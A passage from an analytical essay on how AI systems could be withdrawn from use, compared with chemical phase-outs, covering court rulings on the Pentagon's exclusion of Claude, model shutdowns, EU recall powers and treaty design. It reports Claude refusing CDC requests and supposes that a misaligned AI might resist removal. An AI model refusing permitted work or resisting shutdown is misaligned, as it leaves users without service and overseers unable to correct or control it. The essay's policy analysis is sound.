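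The second case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the removal while it considered the case. On 25 September it ruled for the department by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in this case, unlike the one in the California case, does not require a supplier to have hostile intent. The department only had to show that its worry was reasonable, and the judges accepted that lives could be lost if Claude refused a task during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law required hostile intent too.

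Both courts considered an incident in which Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals court treated it as evidence that the model might refuse again. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court also relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude and could offer updates to it. Every company that supplies such a model does the same, so the ruling could give the department wide power to remove other suppliers' models.

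The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### Models that their providers switched off

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can switch it off for every customer at once, which it can't do with a model whose weights it has published. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check users' nationalities. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access.

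There is little public evidence of what customers did during the suspension. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few customers could have built much around it. The order did not cover the company's older models, and most customers could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. The suspension shows that a government can get a hosted model switched off quickly, but it provides little evidence about removing one that people depend on.

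OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been available for more than a year, and many users protested. Some had built workflows around it, and others had become emotionally attached to it. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could still have been several hundred thousand people. They protested too, but OpenAI went ahead. As with Britain's last coal plant, the final shutdown came after nearly everyone had switched to alternatives.

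Users' attachment to a model is a poor guide to whether it is good for them. Several families have sued OpenAI, claiming that GPT-4o encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. If those claims are right, some of the people most at risk from the model may also have been the most opposed to losing it.

### The European Union's recall powers

In the EU's AI Act, "withdrawal" means only stopping a system from reaching new customers, while a "recall" takes back or disables a system that customers already have. If a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system. It can also act against a high-risk system that follows the rules but still endangers people's health, safety or rights.

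For general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-4o, the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have announced a recall under the Act by late 2026. That is weak evidence about whether they would announce one, because the power to fine is only months old and most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

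The closest precedent came under privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, until it had given users more information and control. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and estimated that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose, so part of the recovery may have come from people evading the ban rather than learning to work without ChatGPT.

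### Government systems that agencies cancelled

Public agencies have withdrawn many simpler systems. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Joanna Redden and her colleagues found 61 cases in which agencies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused an automated decision system. The systems were used for tasks such as predicting crime, looking for benefit fraud and scoring the risk to a child. Some agencies stopped because the system didn't work well enough, and others stopped after lawsuits, critical press coverage or campaigns by civil society groups. The researchers concluded that challenging a system already in use takes a lot of work and money.

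The list can include only cancellations that left some public trace, and nobody knows how many systems agencies were using in total. It therefore can't show how often an agency gives up a system that performs badly, or how many systems are dropped without public notice.

In some well-known cases, people took over from the withdrawn system. When the pandemic cancelled exams in 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical model that lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. After four days of protests, the government let students have their teachers' grades if these were higher, which it could do quickly because teachers had already submitted them. The same month, Britain's Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, after campaigners challenged it in court. Officials already made the final decisions and continued to do so. Both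 withdrawals would have been much harder if people had stopped doing this work years earlier.

### What remains after a system is gone

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that switching off an AI system leaves lasting effects in the organisation that used it, and divides these into six kinds.

| Kind of debris | What remains |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People still distrust the organisation |
| Accountability | Nobody has accepted responsibility for the failure |
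| Capability | Staff have lost the skills the system replaced |
| Data | The system's mistakes are still in the records |
| Procedural | Staff still follow routines designed around the system |
| Equity | People the system harmed are still worse off |

One of the two cases the paper uses to support this is a hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Frimpong acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of how the tool affected Amazon's hiring after the company dropped it, so the case shows only that such effects are plausible.

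The Dutch case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and a parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many fell into debt. The government resigned in January 2021, and later that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. This is good evidence that harm and distrust can outlast a system, but officials and harsh repayment rules also caused much of the damage, and most of it began while the algorithm was running. There is little evidence from this case about whether staff lost skills or kept old routines.

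Studies elsewhere have found some direct evidence of lost skills. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a firm that stopped using software for managing fixed assets and found that its accountants had forgotten how to do parts of the work. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% of those done without the aid after its introduction. The study was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or a change in patients could explain some of the fall.

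Frimpong proposes a checklist for retiring a system, starting with a record of the decisions it influenced. Nobody seems to have tested the checklist, but that first step is sensible. If a system wrongly marked 1,000 of 100,000 case files as suspicious, deleting the system would leave those marks in place. An agency that had not recorded which files the system scored might have to recheck all 100,000, much as cities that lost track of their lead pipes now have to dig to find them.

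## Whether the conditions that removed chemicals hold for AI

Some proposals for controlling AI cite the chemical phase-outs as precedents. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one international laboratory develop advanced AI, with a ban on training powerful models anywhere else. It includes the Montreal Protocol and the end of leaded gasoline among its examples of countries cooperating against comparable dangers, but it doesn't address whether governments would accept the plan. In the terms of a chemical phase-out, the plan is mainly a ban on new production, and the models people already use are the installed stock.

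Others think the ozone case is a poor guide. When Tom Dlal praised the Montreal Protocol on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, one commenter called ozone an "exceptionally easy problem" because a few companies made CFCs in a few factories and could easily replace the chemicals. The commenter was right about the factories, but most substitutes became practical only after the treaty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) expects AI to be harder because it develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and gives competitors a more immediate advantage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents because they include inspections. But ordinary businesses never depended on those weapons, so the chemical phase-outs are a better guide to withdrawing something in wide use.

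The six conditions from the chemical cases give very different results for withdrawing one company's model than for withdrawing all general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

| Condition | One company's hosted model | All general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Workable substitute | Yes | Partly |
| Few producers | Yes | Partly |
| A producer gains | Yes | No |
| Clear signal | Partly | Partly |
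| Small installed stock | Yes | No |
| Payment or penalties | – | No |

The right-hand column is identical to the coding for PFAS as a group, whose phase-out is still undecided.

### Substitutes that get worse with time

Users of an AI model can usually switch to another developer's, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. If a model proves dangerous, switching helps only if the replacement doesn't have the same fault. It may well have, because developers use similar methods and training data.

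If all such models have to go, the substitutes are older software and people. Organisations did most of this work without AI a few years ago, so these substitutes can work. But chemical companies improved the replacements for CFCs as the ban approached, whereas staff who stop doing a task leave or forget how to do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that this loss of skills will begin before AI can do the job, because firms have less reason to train people for work they expect to automate, and people have less reason to learn it.

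Suppose a benefits office employed 100 caseworkers, each handling 100 cases a week, until an AI system let it manage with 20. If the office has to switch the system off, those 20 can handle only 2,000 of the 10,000 cases that arrive each week. Even if it hires 80 people immediately, a backlog of 208,000 cases (8,000 × 26) would build up during their six months of training. If the full staff could then handle 10% more cases than arrived, clearing the backlog would take four years.

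### Few developers, but not a fixed number

Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that few organisations can afford it. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough. The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Officials could therefore monitor chips much as they monitored CFC factories.

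The number of developers could grow, however. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects some economists' prediction that AI will become a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve most cheaply. Those economists reason that training a model is expensive but answering a question is cheap. If the paper is right, competition will probably benefit customers but give regulators more firms to watch.

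Better training methods also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations outside MAGIC, their proposed international AI consortium. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a developer could train an equally capable model after five years with a thirty-second of the computing power. To keep covering such models, the limit would have to fall by the same factor, and it would then apply to many more organisations. CFC regulators did not have this problem, because a kilogram of CFC-12 always does the same damage.

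### Who would gain from a withdrawal

When a regulator removes one model, rival developers gain customers, but removing all models could threaten some developers' survival. DuPont and 3M earned very little of their revenue from the chemicals they gave up, whereas AI models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Microsoft could survive on their other products, though they have invested heavily in AI.

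A developer with a safer kind of model could profit from a ban on other kinds, as DuPont profited from selling CFC substitutes. Popular histories of ozone disagree about whether a substitute has to exist before a ban. *The Success and Failure of the Montreal Protocol* states that the big producers supported a phase-out only after they had found substitutes. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) states that DuPont announced workable substitutes shortly after the treaty. The patent record fits the second account better, since most of the research followed the prospect of regulation. AI developers may likewise put little money into safer designs until they expect a rule that rewards them. But chemists in 1987 already had promising molecules to work on, and nobody can yet be sure that AI researchers have an equivalent.

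### Evidence of harm without a blood test

Regulators can learn about AI's dangers from incident reports, which describe harm that has already happened, and from evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Unlike most of the evidence on lead or asbestos, evaluations can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone.

A blood test shows how much lead a person has absorbed even if nobody suspected exposure. Neither incident reports nor evaluations measure harm from AI this way. Incident reports depend on someone noticing the harm and linking it to AI, so a rise in reports may only mean that more people are looking. Evaluations can miss rare failures. If a model does nothing dangerous in 10,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, 1.2 billion users each making one request a week would encounter about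 360,000 failures a week.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, using figures such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount those systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure dependence on AI, and so show how hard it was becoming to withdraw, but they would not measure harm. Sales of leaded gasoline similarly measured how much lead people burned but not how much reached their blood.

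Another difficulty is that the first clear sign of the worst harms might be the catastrophe itself. The ozone hole was alarming, but there was still time to act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses CFCs as a precedent only for the environmental damage from data centres. Its precedent for a gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped to wipe nearly $1 trillion off American share prices. Firms had spent years automating their trading, but the market fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. Regulators responded with automatic pauses in trading, and the firms kept using their programs.

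The Flash Crash was a useful warning because the market recovered. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could lead governments to coordinate on AI, and recommends preparing for one. Preparation makes sense, but a plan that depends on a crisis works only if the first one is small enough to recover from. Even an obvious disaster may not lead governments to coordinate, since the deaths at the tetraethyl lead plants led only to temporary local bans.

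### Hosted models and published weights

Hosted models are much easier to remove than asbestos because the provider can switch one off without anyone having to find and dismantle millions of copies. Customers still have to rebuild whatever they had organised around the model.

Open-weight models are closer to an installed stock, because once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and the developer can't get the copies back. They are worse in one respect, because refrigerators and roofs eventually wear out, while a file can last as long as someone keeps copying it.

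The computing power needed to run a model depends on its size. A 1-trillion-parameter model, stored at half a byte per parameter, takes up 500 gigabytes. Running it would require something like a server with eight 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, which is beyond most households, and governments could order cloud companies and data centres not to run it. A 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. A ban on its private use would be about as hard to enforce as a ban on mercury in small gold mines.

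Restricting sales of new chips would reduce the available computing power only slowly. If chips last five years on average and retire at random, 37% remain after five years and 14% after ten. The remaining chips would also run permitted software, so officials would need to know what each data centre was doing. Most users will drop an old model anyway when a better one appears, but someone who wants it for a harmful purpose may keep using it.

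A misaligned AI system, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, might also resist removal. No chemical does this, so the chemical phase-outs offer no guidance on it.

### Rival states and trade limits

The Montreal Protocol drew in reluctant countries with money and trade limits. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) considers this mix a model for dealing with cyber threats. MAGIC's members would similarly deny AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Few countries can make advanced chips, so this could hurt most outsiders badly.

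But a country that stays out of an AI agreement may gain a commercial or military advantage over the countries that join, as well as a free ride on their restraint. In the earlier payoff example for the ozone treaty, once ten other countries had joined, joining was worth 5 to the last country and staying out was worth 0. Suppose that a country that keeps developing AI also gains 0.6 for each country that stops. Staying out is then worth 6, so the last country refuses to join. If the trade penalty for staying out rises from 1 to 1.2 for each member, staying out is worth 4, and joining is better again.

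The penalty therefore has to harm an outsider more than racing ahead would benefit it. Denying chips could do that to a country that can't make its own. It would harm China less, because China is building its own chip industry, and would do very little harm to the United States, which is home to the leading chip designers and AI developers.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers a treaty between NATO countries and China that would limit the computing power used to train a model. Some researchers hope that each member could hold a digital key to the others' AI hardware and use it to stop a member that cheats. Finke assumes this won't be possible, which leaves fear of a damaged reputation as the main reason to comply. No country has left the Montreal Protocol, but the United States has left both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris climate agreement.

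States sometimes hold back from powerful technologies. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Maas has gathered about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and thinks people underestimate how common such cases are because unbuilt weapons are easy to forget. Some of his examples have other explanations. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to cultural preferences, such as the view that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries probably mattered at least as much.

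Maas finds that restraint was more likely when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. He finds these features weak or absent for AI, and doesn't conclude that restraint would be easy. Most of his cases also concern technologies that few people used yet, so they are better evidence about stopping development than about withdrawing technologies already in use.

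### How much use grows during a delay

ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in March 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, a rate of about 79% a year. The table shows how many weekly users it would have after a further delay if it kept growing at that percentage rate, or if it kept adding the same number of users each year.

| Delay from September 2026 | Same percentage growth | Same number of new users a year |
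|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2 years | 3.9 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 3 years | 6.9 billion | 2.6 billion |

The three-year figure in the middle column is impossible, because only about 6 billion people use the internet. More than a billion of them live in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Growth has to slow as fewer potential users remain, and it has already begun to slow. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so it grew by about 7% a month before then and under 4% a month afterwards.

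The right-hand column is therefore more plausible, though it may also be too high. It still implies that a three-year delay would more than double the number of users. Dependence could keep growing after that number levels off, as people and firms hand over more of their work to AI.

Three years would be quick for a treaty, since the Montreal Protocol took effect more than three and a half years after scientists reported the ozone hole. The *Red Lines* campaign asked governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by October.

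The notice period for leaving a treaty could also be too long for the pace of AI development. A country can leave the Montreal Protocol with a year's notice. Finke cites estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months and that the fastest construction of a large AI data centre took about four months. A year's notice would give a departing country time to build a data centre and use it while the others waited. Finke therefore recommends a notice period of four months, which is shorter than in most treaties.

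AI's speed makes a withdrawal easier in some ways. Switching AI suppliers took the Pentagon months, whereas replacing refrigerators took decades. But regulators benefit from this speed only if they act before the alternatives disappear.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike. A less obvious reason is that these institutions need human work. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, whose wages support much of the spending that guides what firms produce. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

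If AI replaces that work, institutions have less reason to serve people. The paper compares this with states that rely on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Yet each firm has good reason to adopt AI because competitors that do will have lower costs, and each government fears falling behind its rivals.

A remedy in one area can also create a problem in another. If a government taxes AI companies to pay an income to people who have lost their jobs, it protects those people's living standards, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think such changes could eventually become irreversible, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

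This would be an extreme form of lock-in. No single product would be obviously to blame, and by the time people wanted to withdraw AI, they might no longer have the power to force its withdrawal.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the argument includes the pressures that speed AI up but not the opposition AI would provoke. People act on what they believe is coming, which is how a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives, and change how it develops.

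The chemical cases partly support Jedlička. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans before the 1978 ban, and asbestos use was falling long before the EPA first tried to ban it. But those customers had alternatives, and they kept their jobs and votes whatever they bought. Opposition to AI would be strongest while employers and governments still need people's work, so Jedlička's argument is more convincing as a warning about delay than as a forecast that nobody will resist.

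### Preparing to withdraw an AI system

An organisation can prepare for the withdrawal of an AI system without expecting one. An inventory is easiest to make when systems are installed, as the search for old lead pipes shows. It should list each AI system, the model and version behind it, the work it does and the decisions it has influenced. It should also cover AI inside other companies' products, because even after 3M stopped making PFAS, it found the chemicals in parts it had bought.

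Fallback capacity costs money every year, but perhaps less than managers fear. Suppose AI lets a worker do 30% more in a day, and staff work without it one day in 20. The office loses about 1% of its output (0.3/26). In return, staff stay in practice and managers learn which tasks their staff can no longer do without AI. These practice days wouldn't be enough for an office that had already cut most of its staff. Hospitals and grid operators may need to keep more people than they use on a normal day.

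Monitoring should not depend only on reports from the companies that sell AI systems, just as the search for illegal CFC-11 couldn't rely on official reports. Outside evaluators would need access to the models. Researchers could also test how well doctors or caseworkers perform without AI, and repeating the same tests every few years would be closer to the American blood-lead survey than counting incidents is.

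Contracts and treaties should include exit terms from the start. A customer can ask a provider to give several months' notice before withdrawing a model, and to supply the customer's data in a form that another system can read. Governments need to agree on when restrictions should end as well as how a member can leave. Finke looked at nine international agreements, including the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the agreement altogether. He recommends limiting AI for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. He would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.
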